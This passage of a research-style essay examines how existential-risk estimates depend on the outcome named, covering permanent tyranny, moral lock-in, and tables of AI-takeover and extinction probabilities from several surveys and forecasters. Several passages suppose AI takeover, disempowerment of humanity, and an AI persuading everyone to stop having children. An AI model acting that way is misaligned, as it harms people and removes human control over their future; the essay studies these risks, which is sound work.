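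North Korea's history suggests that a totalitarian regime can survive succession. The state was founded in 1948, and power has passed from father to son twice. Throughout that time it has had richer and freer neighbours, which on Caplan's account should have weakened it. This is evidence against the idea that totalitarian states always soften within a generation or two, though one case doesn't show that a regime could last for ever.

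A longer dataset would not solve the main problem, because every regime in it would still have had mortal leaders and none would have ruled the whole world. We could learn a great deal about how quickly such dictatorships fall and still not know how long a global one with immortal leaders would last.

### Moral mistakes and their correction

A future can also be flawed without a dictator. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) points out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishments and rigid class systems. These practices came from people's moral beliefs, not from a shortage of resources, and even the victims often didn't see that the practices were wrong.

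Some of these mistakes lasted for thousands of years. Hammurabi's laws regulated slavery in Babylon in about 1750 BC, and Brazil was the last country in the Americas to abolish it, in 1888. Christian rulers executed people for heresy as early as 385, and Spain did so as late as 1826.

An optimist will point out that people corrected these mistakes, extended the vote and gave women legal rights. If people became wiser because they were better educated and freer to argue, we might expect them to correct today's mistakes too.

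But the corrections were not independent. Many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), so dozens of abolitions may be little better evidence than a few. The essay adds that modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Still, enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by revolt before Britain banned the slave trade, so abolition didn't depend entirely on Britain.

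Haiti's example also suggests a limit to this kind of progress. People who suffer an injustice can protest, strike or rebel, but chickens can't, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. If moral progress has depended on victims speaking up, it may not reach those who can't.

Our count of past moral corrections also suffers from a selection effect. We call a change in values a correction if it brought people closer to what we now believe, so the past is bound to look like progress. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. No Cathars remain to argue that they were right, so nobody counts the loss of their beliefs as an uncorrected moral mistake.

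Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, uses history as a base rate for pessimism. Nearly every past society was guilty of some terrible wrong that it failed to recognise, so ours probably is too. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, while they went on crucifying people and owning slaves. Williams also argues from the number of ways to go wrong. If we are 95% sure that each of 15 independent practices is not a moral catastrophe, the chance that we are right about all of them is

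0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%

Williams's argument concerns mistakes that exist now, but a mistake that people later correct is not an existential catastrophe. The risk of a flawed realization depends on whether any large mistake remains when society's values become fixed. If there were 20 such mistakes and each independently had a 90% chance of being corrected in time, the chance of correcting all 20 would be about 12%. The risk could therefore be high even with a very good record of moral progress, if one remaining mistake could ruin most of the future.

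### How much could one mistake cost?

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, safe and very happy. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. They argue that this world might still miss most of what was possible. It might be tiny compared with a civilisation that filled a galaxy, or its people might misunderstand what makes a life go well.

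They suggest thinking of the future's value as many factors multiplied together. If there are ten factors and society scores 80% on each, the result is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of the best possible. If the factors were added instead, the score would be 80%.

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, uses this view to compare two aims. Let *S* be the chance of surviving this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future worth roughly nothing, and *F* the value of the future if we do survive, as a fraction of the best feasible one. Eliminating the catastrophes would add (1 − *S*) × *F* to the expected value of the future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add *S* × (1 − *F*). With the figures from his example earlier (80% for *S* and 10% for *F*), these come to

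0.2 × 0.1 = 2% and 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

Better futures then offer 36 times as much potential gain as survival. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the catastrophes.

The ratio is very sensitive to *F*. If *F* were 80%, both aims would have the same amount to gain. Valuing a future at 10% of the best is also a more demanding judgement than it sounds, because on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale such a future is only as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Many people would refuse to exchange the common-sense utopia for that gamble, or even for one with much better odds. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, but they argue that most plausible moral theories lead to it.

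A low score also needn't mean a bad life for anyone. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* stresses that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could still be vastly better than the present.

### Would reflection and trade solve the problem?

Perhaps people would reach a very good future even if only a few of the possible futures were very good. Many moral disagreements are partly disagreements about facts, and advanced AI could help settle the factual ones. People who had everything they wanted for themselves might also spend more on others.

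*Convergence and Compromise* doubts that this would bring people's values close enough together. People today mostly agree that health and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any goal. Small differences in people's goals could still lead them far apart over time, just as two walkers who set off in slightly different directions are close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. Wealth also hasn't made people especially generous so far. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes could earn.

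Trade is the more promising answer because it doesn't require agreement. One group might care mostly about ordinary human happiness and another about creating as many happy minds as possible. If the first took the Milky Way and the second took every other galaxy within reach, each would get nearly everything it wanted. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) similarly argues that rivals with different values may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for complete control.

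This would work less well if both groups wanted as much of the universe as they could get. A group could also do great damage by extorting resources with threats to create whatever the other side most hated. And trade requires several groups with something to trade, so a world dictatorship would remove this safeguard along with the others.

MacAskill once estimated that the future, if humanity survives, would have less than 1% of the value it could have. Arguments like these led him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%, which is at least five times higher but still implies that a near-best future is unlikely.

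Another objection is that we can't improve the distant future because the effects of our actions would wash out, as the effects of nearly all past actions eventually have. MacAskill answers that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before settling in one slot. He also thinks the objection would undermine the usual case against AI takeover. AI systems would probably build their own civilisation after taking over, and if we can't predict which civilisations will be better, we can't say that theirs would be worse.

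He is less confident that anyone knows what to do, and he thinks this is the strongest argument against his view. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a reader's critique, finds the central argument surprisingly robust but considers the series too speculative about how the future will go.

### Could any observed frequency bound the risk?

Slavery shows how estimates based on past events can go wrong. In 1700, after some 3,450 years of slavery without a general abolition, the 0.1 standard would have put the chance of abolition in the next two centuries at no more than 12%. By 1888 slavery was illegal throughout the Americas. Hindsight makes this an easy example to pick, but other estimates can fail for the same reason. The formula assumes a constant rate, and the conditions that kept slavery in place changed. If AGI arrives, the conditions that have kept mistakes and dictatorships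 temporary may change too.

Humanity has almost no exposure time from which to estimate the rate of permanent lock-in, because nobody has yet had the technology in the table. People with different values would also count different events. Moorhouse and MacAskill list religious, environmentalist, socialist and pro-life views on which the present world is already a moral catastrophe, each for a different reason. So past frequencies can't give a useful upper bound on the risk of a flawed future.

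Caplan relies on judgement instead, giving a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of *perpetual* totalitarianism is much lower, which is compatible with his figure, since a regime could last 1,000 years and then fall. Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, would call such a regime an existential catastrophe if it left humanity more likely to collapse or die out than to fulfil its potential, and a dark age otherwise.

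Caplan's estimate depends heavily on political unity. It falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25% if there is only one. If those were the only possibilities, his 5% would imply about a 20% chance of a single world state. We can observe the number of countries, and it has moved in the reassuring direction, with United Nations membership growing from 51 states in 1945 to 193 today. But there could still be 193 member states if one country's AI systems gave it power over all the others.

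## How much do published risk estimates depend on the outcome named?

Most published figures for existential risk are personal judgements, including Caplan's 5%. Caplan said exactly which outcome he meant, but many people don't, or others change the outcome when they repeat the number. Among people who have given separate figures for different outcomes, some think a broader category of disaster is only slightly more likely than extinction or mass death, while others think it is dozens of times more likely.

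### Numbers that change their meaning

In 2013 Bostrom wrote that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10% to 20%. He supported this with two figures, both of which concern extinction. The first, 19%, was the median answer in an informal poll, mainly of academic experts on global catastrophes. The other comes from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Over a century that comes to

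1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The Stern figure was an input to an economic calculation of how much to discount the future, not a forecast. Bostrom warned that the people in the poll might not be representative and that the true risk could be substantially higher or lower. If extinction alone has a 19% chance, a total of 20% leaves one percentage point for all existential catastrophes that people survive. Bostrom had earlier considered some of those outcomes substantially probable, so figures for extinction probably understate the total he meant.

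In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Wiblin made the opposite mistake with Ord's estimates when he introduced the table of risks as chances of human extinction within a hundred years. Ord then described the total, 1 in 6, as the chance that humanity fails to get through the century "with our potential intact". He explicitly included an irrevocable collapse of civilisation and climate change that had passed the point of no return.

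The largest number in the table, 1 in 10 for AI, is even further from an estimate of extinction. Ord gave about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future, which together make 10%. People could lose control of their future without anyone dying, so 10% is only an upper limit on Ord's estimate of extinction from AI.

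Ord also did not separate the two outcomes when he made the survival argument in the interview. He applied it to an *existential* risk of 1% per century, although humanity's 2,000 centuries of survival are direct evidence only about extinction.

Later authors have repeated the confusion. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reprints Ord's figures as chances of "actually causing human extinction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists experts' p(doom) ("probability of doom") figures, including 50% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as estimates of human extinction. But its footnote defines p(doom) as the probability of existentially catastrophic outcomes. Without knowing which definition each expert had in mind, we can't tell whether two people on the list disagree.

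### One person, several answers

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said on a podcast that there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most people dead. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* gave only the top of that range in its headline and began by describing the possible end of humanity.

In 2023, after seeing people misinterpret numbers he had quoted on a podcast, Christiano published separate estimates for several outcomes:

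- He gave AI takeover a 22% chance. Of this, 15 points came from systems that people build and 7 from later systems that AI builds.
- He gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 points, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for 9.
- He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within the same ten years.

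Christiano's 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia or unwise commitments. In more than half of these bad futures (26 of the 46 percentage points), most people are still alive after ten years. The gap between the 46% and the risk of extinction alone would be even wider, because by "most people" Christiano meant more than half of humanity, and a disaster could kill that many without killing everyone.

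Christiano said readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another, so I wouldn't rely on the exact ratio of 2.3 between 46% and 20%. The comparison is still useful because the same person made both estimates at the same time, with the same view of how AI would develop.

Other people see much less difference between the outcomes. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told the Doom Debates podcast that his p(doom) was about 12% and that the chance of extinction by 2050 was at least 9%. On those figures, extinction by 2050 makes up at least three-quarters of his p(doom).

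### A survey that joined the two outcomes

The largest survey of AI researchers asked about extinction and disempowerment together, so its results don't show how respondents would divide the risk between the two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers collected in late 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. They were asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who saw a 10% chance that everyone would die and one who saw a 10% chance that everyone would live powerlessly could therefore give the same answer. The paper nevertheless puts these results under a heading about human extinction.

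Grace and colleagues varied the rest of the question. Each respondent saw only one of the first three versions in the table. The last row comes from a separate question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| What researchers estimated | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
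| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| The effects are extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction", assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

These answers are logically inconsistent. Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median doubled when the question mentioned loss of control. The difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 survey also produced the same medians. Perhaps people find a disaster easier to believe in when the question suggests how it could happen.

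The last row is also odd, because "extremely bad" ought to cover at least as much as extinction and permanent disempowerment, but its mean is the lowest of the four. That question asked people to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes, which may have made them consider the good ones more carefully. Grace and colleagues infer from the similar medians that most of the probability researchers gave to "extremely bad" outcomes was for extinction or disempowerment. They may be right, but we still don't know how much was for extinction alone.

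### Separate thresholds for death and extinction

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked about deaths in a way that makes comparison easier. Experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years and the chance that it would reduce the population below 5,000, which the tournament counted as extinction.

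The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of the less deadly disaster by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of extinction, while the median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. The first estimate was about 5.6 times the second for superforecasters and four times for experts. For 2030, the superforecasters' figures were 0.01% and 0.0001%, a ratio of 100. They may have thought that AI could cause a terrible accident within a few years but would need much longer to be able to find and kill nearly everyone.

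The choice of outcome also changed which danger looked worst. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. But they thought AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) suggests this is because people in bunkers and on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI system could look for survivors.

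Neither threshold measures existential catastrophe. Humanity might recover completely after losing a tenth of its population, and a permanent takeover that killed nobody would meet neither threshold. The ratios show how strongly forecasts depend on the number of deaths, but we can't use them to convert an estimate of extinction risk into an estimate of existential risk.

### Where sceptics and worried experts agree

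In the institute's later study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked sceptics and concerned experts about a wider range of harms. The median probability given for extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned experts. The study also reports medians for more specific outcomes.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned group | Sceptics |
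|---|---|---|
| AI deliberately causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| The population falls by more than half, but people survive | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being becomes very low, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being becomes very low, mainly because of AI itself or accidents | 1% | 2.5% |

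"Very low" means that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. The median country in 2020–2022, Bolivia, scored about 5.7.

The groups disagreed greatly about extinction, but their totals for the other harms were nearly the same. Adding the last three rows gives 8% for the concerned group and 7.5% for the sceptics. Medians don't strictly add up, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the sceptics mainly doubted that AI would kill everyone and still saw other serious dangers this century.

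Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that at least one of the six outcomes would happen by 2100. The concerned group's median was 35% and the sceptics' was 7.6%, a ratio of less than five. For existential catastrophe, as the study defined it, the ratio was 167. When the forecast for the wider set of harms covered the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

The wider set also differs from existential catastrophe. It could include a few decades of misery from which people later recovered, but it would exclude permanent rule by AI systems that kept everyone comfortable. The study's participants separately estimated when AI would have more influence than people over how the future goes. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, although some participants didn't think such a change would necessarily be bad.

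Participants' comments confirm that the definition affected their answers. One member of the concerned group lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55%, partly because they gave more weight to a takeover that didn't immediately kill everyone. They gave a 10% chance to a takeover without extinction, which the study counted only if civilisation also collapsed. A sceptic raised their estimate after noticing that a long collapse counted, then lowered it after working out that an economy small enough to count would probably mean the death of at least 85% of humanity.

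### How large is the gap?

The next table compares estimates by the same person or group. The ratio is the wider estimate divided by the narrower one.

| Who made the estimates | Wider outcome | Narrower outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin | Doom: 12% | Extinction by 2050: at least 9% | At most 1.3 |
| Concerned group, by 2100 | Any of six severe harms: 35% | Extinction or lasting collapse: 20% | 1.8 |
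| Christiano, within ten years of powerful AI | Irreversibly damaged future: 46% | Most people die: 20% | 2.3 |
| AI experts in the tournament, by 2100 | More than 10% of people die: 12% | Fewer than 5,000 people left: 3% | 4 |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | More than 10% of people die: 2.13% | Fewer than 5,000 people left: 0.38% | 5.6 |
| Sceptics, by 2100 | Any of six severe harms: 7.6% | Extinction or lasting collapse: 0.12% | 63 |

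Each row uses its own pair of outcomes, so we shouldn't average the ratios. But the two groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study answered identical questions, and their ratios still differ by a factor of about 36. This is because someone who thinks extinction has a 20% chance can't give any wider outcome more than five times that, whereas someone who starts at 0.12% can give a ratio of several hundred.

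No single multiplier therefore converts estimates of extinction risk into estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe. The difference between the two risks matters most to people who think extinction very unlikely, including anyone persuaded by the argument from humanity's survival record.

### Why surveys differ even when the outcome doesn't

Risk estimates can differ widely even when the outcome is the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard University that answered a question adapted from Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers. Both groups estimated the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment, but the audience's median answer before the event was in the range 40% to 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. People who choose to attend such an event may already be worried. The organisers had also added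 a phrase about "unimpeded" AI progress and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

The way a question is asked can change risk estimates more than the outcome it names. In a study of the general public cited by Grace and colleagues, college graduates' median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% in one version of the question and about 1 in 15 million in another, which first showed them example odds for other unlikely events. Question format may influence AI researchers less, but none of the differences in definition among the estimates in the table has nearly as large an effect.

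Estimates also differ in their time limits and assumptions. A 10% chance of extinction within the next decade would mean a total risk of about 54% by 2100 if the risk stayed at 10% per decade, but only 10% if the danger passed after ten years. We therefore can't compare a ten-year estimate directly with the concerned group's 20% for extinction or collapse by 2100. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by 2100 when they assumed that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

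The estimates aren't independent, either. Tournament participants could read Ord's 10% and a similar figure from Carlsmith in the background material, and one participant suspected that many forecasters had treated these as the pessimistic extreme. Both figures describe existential catastrophe, while the forecasters were estimating extinction. If the participant is right, confusing the two outcomes may have influenced the forecasts as well as how people reported them.

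Forecasters' track records so far do not settle which estimates of long-term risk to trust. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on short-range questions with their views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were neither consistently more nor consistently less worried than the rest.

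## When is extinction the better outcome to measure?

The main argument for measuring extinction is that people who estimate its risk have the same event in mind. Two people's estimates of existential risk might differ because only one of them thinks a comfortable life under AI rule would be a catastrophe. However, measuring extinction leaves out the many existential catastrophes that people would survive.

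### An event that people can recognise

Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed the expected-value definition, but they also see advantages in a simpler one that covers only extinction. Extinction is a natural place to draw the line, and everybody understands the word, whereas "existential risk" is jargon. They therefore recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that term is adequate. It is adequate for an asteroid large enough to kill everybody, but not for their example of a totalitarian regime that destroys most of humanity's potential thousands of years before the last person dies.

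Even writers who care about terminology can confuse extinction with existential catastrophe. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, argues that opposing "human extinction" means little until we define the phrase. Yet the same article gives a range of 16% to 30% for estimates of the probability of human extinction this century. The lower figure appears to be Ord's 1 in 6, which covers every kind of existential catastrophe.

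Greaves calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts, such as "value" or "desirable". Among existing definitions of existential catastrophe, only those based on premature extinction are purely descriptive. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her that a descriptive definition might have advantages. For example, it might make existential risk easier to discuss for scientists who avoid explicit value judgements.

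Greaves isn't convinced that a descriptive definition of existential catastrophe is better than an evaluative one. Scientists could use an evaluative concept to decide which events matter, then study those events in descriptive terms. A descriptive definition also doesn't remove disagreements about values. Suppose two people disagree about how good a future of contented foragers would be. If they define existential catastrophe by lost value, they will disagree about whether this future is one. If they define it as extinction, they will agree that it isn't, but they may disagree about how bad an existential catastrophe would be. Greaves doesn't think either disagreement is clearly easier to discuss.

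Extinction is also less clear than it looks. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, asks whether "intelligent life" would have survived if a volcanic winter killed every human but spared the chimpanzees. An essay in Salon (2023) distinguishes three kinds of extinction:

- **Terminal extinction:** *Homo sapiens* dies out forever.
- **Final extinction:** *Homo sapiens* dies out and leaves no successors.
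- **Normative extinction:** humanity has successors, but they lack some important quality.

If sentient AI systems replaced us, humanity would be gone (terminal extinction) but would have successors (so not final extinction). Anyone who estimates extinction risk should therefore say which kind they mean. Terminal extinction is the easiest to check, because we don't have to judge what counts as a successor.

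*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter critical of Bostrom, objects that nobody would be left to confirm an extinction. But we can see that extinction hasn't happened, whereas we can't always rule out a lock-in. Still, survival gives us only limited help in judging forecasts. If one person gives extinction by 2100 a 20% chance and another gives it 0.1%, finding people alive in 2100 would favour the lower forecast by only 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25 to one.

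### Whose idea of potential?

Under Bostrom's 2013 classification, a nuclear war that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe, and so is a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technological progress. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp doubt that many people would put these in the same category. They think the classification depends on wanting technology to transform human nature, wanting as much total well-being as possible, and giving overwhelming importance to the distant future. In a survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes the view that we should maximise well-being.

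Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, makes a similar complaint despite favouring the view that more happy people make the world better. If a civilisation lived happily on Earth until the sun died, its failure to settle space could still count as an existential catastrophe. People might choose that future if they all adopted a moral view on which vast numbers of extra people aren't needed. Arepo thinks such a future shouldn't count as a catastrophe by definition.

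Torres argues that no facts could settle what "potential" means. Some people think humanity would fulfil its potential by returning to hunting and gathering, which is close to Ord's example of a future that destroys that potential.

Ord can reply that people with very different moral views could use his definition, each with their own idea of a good future. He leaves open what humanity's potential is, and proposes that we first make ourselves safe, then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to aim for.

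Anyone who thinks some futures are much better than others can ask what would permanently rule out the better ones. This is a good answer to the charge that the concept of existential catastrophe belongs to one ideology. People with different values would agree on some of the answers, such as a world where nearly everyone lives in misery under a government nobody can remove. Cremer and Kemp themselves suggest starting with dystopias that are bad under most theories of value.

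Even if the reply is right, there is no single figure for existential risk. Suppose everyone agrees that this century has a 1% chance of extinction, a 2% chance of a miserable permanent tyranny, and a 20% chance of a comfortable but permanent technological plateau. Someone who thinks humanity's potential depends on advanced technology would put existential risk at 23%, while someone who would be happy with the plateau would put it at 3%.

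Cremer and Kemp also doubt that we can make humanity safe first and decide what we value later, because we need some idea of what we value to recognise a threat to it. They mention Bostrom's argument that dangerous inventions might require worldwide surveillance. Some people would see such surveillance as protecting humanity's potential, and others as a step towards permanent tyranny.

*Endgame Philosophy* makes the different objection that Bostrom's definition excludes genocides, even though they permanently destroy peoples and ways of life. Measuring extinction wouldn't answer this objection, because it would exclude genocides too.

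### Can anyone refute a claim of lost potential?

If someone said that humanity lost most of its potential in 1950, longer lives and higher incomes since then wouldn't prove them wrong, because they would be comparing our world with a better one that nobody can observe. We could immediately refute a claim that humanity died out that year.

A claim that humanity has lost its potential is easier to test if the person making it explains how the loss happened. If they blame a regime that they think nobody can overthrow, and people then overthrow it, they were wrong about that regime. But Cremer and Kemp complain that the usual definitions of existential catastrophe are too vague for a risk assessment that other researchers could repeat. The definitions don't specify how much potential must be lost, or how likely the loss must be to last.

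Researchers could use measurable thresholds instead. The table gives three examples, the first two from the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of collapse.

| Measure | Possible threshold | What it would miss | What it might wrongly include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Fewer than one million people | Billions of people living under a permanent tyranny | A small population that flourishes |
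| Output | A world economy below $1 trillion a year | A rich economy that AI systems run for their own ends | A simpler way of life that people freely chose |
| Political control | One government or group of AI systems commands every army, and voters can't remove it | A democracy with a terrible moral mistake in its laws | An emergency government that later gives up power |

Some of the outcomes that the institute's definition covers could be much more pleasant than "extinction or, at best, hell on earth", as Matthews (2024) summarised them in Vox. If 900,000 people shared an economy of $900 billion a year, they would have $1 million each per year, and this would still count as a collapse if it lasted for a million years, the minimum in the definition. That is more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, so nobody could check such a forecast in a useful amount of time.

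A shorter period would make the forecast easier to check but would include disasters from which people later recovered. Forecasters could instead give two numbers, the chance of crossing a threshold by a given date and the chance that the change would then be permanent. Only the first could be checked within a lifetime, but readers could see how much the total depended on a judgement about permanence.

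Greaves points out that people who write a more descriptive definition use their own values and beliefs to decide which cases matter. Their definition is often narrower than the original idea and may leave out the cases that someone with different beliefs considers most important. A population threshold, for instance, suits someone who worries about nuclear winter better than someone who worries about losing control to AI.

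"Recovery" needs a threshold too. According to Arepo, writers use the word for rebuilding industry, for regaining today's technology, and for becoming able to settle space. A society that rebuilt its factories but could never leave Earth would have recovered in the first sense but not the third.

Arepo also argues for concentrating on extinction. If a collapse or dystopia traps humanity on Earth, people will eventually die out there, much sooner than if they had spread into space. Most of the lost value then comes from this early extinction, so we may not need a separate category for unrecoverable states. However, the extinction could come hundreds of thousands of years after the collapse that made it inevitable, so an estimate of extinction by 2100 would miss it. Arepo accepts that the argument also doesn't work for a tyranny that spreads through space and lasts as long as the universe allows.

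### When extinction overstates the loss

Some extinctions might not be bad at all. Torres imagines one in which our descendants evolve into a wiser, healthier and more altruistic species. Greaves says extinction also might not be bad if intelligent, sentient AI systems replaced us. Even AI systems without feelings might not make the future worse if they created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

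If we define humanity broadly enough to include successors, these cases are not human extinction, but some terrible events may not count either. In another of Torres's examples, people copy a religious extremist's mind into a computer. The copy multiplies, becomes superintelligent and kills everyone, then builds a flourishing civilisation across space. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and arguably fulfilled its potential, so Bostrom's definition seems to imply that no existential catastrophe occurred, although Torres notes that Bostrom would call it one. Torres tentatively suggests defining existential risk by the populations we care about. This handles both examples, but only by making the definition depend on our values again.

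Another intelligent species might also evolve on Earth after we are gone. Convergence Analysis quotes Bostrom's view that the fate of that species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Its achievements could still make up for some of the loss. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a species would evolve, and that its future would be worth half as much as ours. Our extinction would then destroy 90% of the value we would otherwise expect. Convergence Analysis accepts that this could in theory make an existential catastrophe not very bad, but doesn't think the possibility should substantially change how much we value preventing one.

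### Would good successors be enough?

Two people may agree that we should prevent human extinction even though one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other wants to replace it with something better. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that if AI systems would live much better lives than humans, we should bring about our own extinction to free resources for them.

Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, resists this conclusion using the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. From the cosmic point of view, it may make no difference whether humans or robots write music and make discoveries, but it can still matter to humans, who feel a kinship with other humans.

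She therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, humanity ends if machines replace us, however well they live. It can also end while *Homo sapiens* survives. Finneron-Burns's three examples are a disaster that leaves a single couple who can't rebuild the population, a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason, and a future in which every human lives a wretched life. Finding living humans would no longer show that humanity had survived, so her definition loses much of the clarity that made extinction attractive as a measure.

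Other philosophers think humanity's survival is valuable in itself, apart from the well-being of future people. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* argues against such views. If well-being is all that matters, successors with equally good lives could in principle make up for the loss of our species.

### How bad would extinction be?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the greatest difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater, because only extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth over the next ten million years.

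Parfit's conclusion depends on whether it is bad for possible people never to exist. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, thinks that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it would cause. Suppose an AI system uses good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. On Torres's view, this need not be bad. By contrast, Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

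The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though he accepts only voluntary extinction. Greaves mentions the priority that some people give to preventing suffering, and the view that humans harm other animals so much that the world would be better without us.

These disagreements matter less if extinction is violent. Torres would still try hard to prevent it, because billions of people would die and the last survivors might despair, knowing that nobody would come after them. But on this view, the death of 99% of humanity would be nearly as bad as the death of everyone, so there is little reason to give extinction a separate category.

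Greaves adds that people who don't think extinction would be very bad may still regard permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. An estimate that covers only extinction would leave out one of the outcomes they most want to prevent.

### Reporting the outcomes separately

Extinction is the better measure when we want to know whether people will survive, or when we want to use humanity's survival record as evidence. It also works well for hazards that would either kill everyone or leave a world that could recover. For AI, where people might survive but lose control, it is better to estimate extinction, unrecoverable collapse, permanent disempowerment and flawed lock-in separately.

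Several researchers have made similar suggestions. Cremer and Kemp propose studying risks separately from ethics. Arepo would ask separately how many people will live in the future and how good their lives will be. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who worked on the institute's forecasts, describes splitting existential catastrophe into two types.

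Separate estimates let readers apply their own values. Someone who doesn't mind our being replaced by happy machines could discount some of the extinction risk, while someone who cares most about human self-government could concentrate on disempowerment. Separate estimates would also show when a policy reduces one risk but increases another. Suppose worldwide surveillance would lower the chance of extinction from 2% to 1% but raise the chance of a permanent tyranny from 1% to 3%. The policy would look like an improvement if we measured only extinction. Adding the two risks together would show the total rising from 3% to 4%, but not that extinction had become less likely and tyranny more likely.

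Separate reporting has drawbacks. Researchers must count each catastrophe only once, even if it fits several categories. They also need an "other" category, or they will leave out dangers that nobody has thought to list. Detailed questions may change the answers, as in the survey where AI researchers' median estimate doubled when the question mentioned losing control of AI. Four numbers are also harder to remember than one, so journalists may report only the most alarming.

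Even with perfect estimates, a government deciding whether to introduce the surveillance would have to judge how bad permanent tyranny is compared with extinction.
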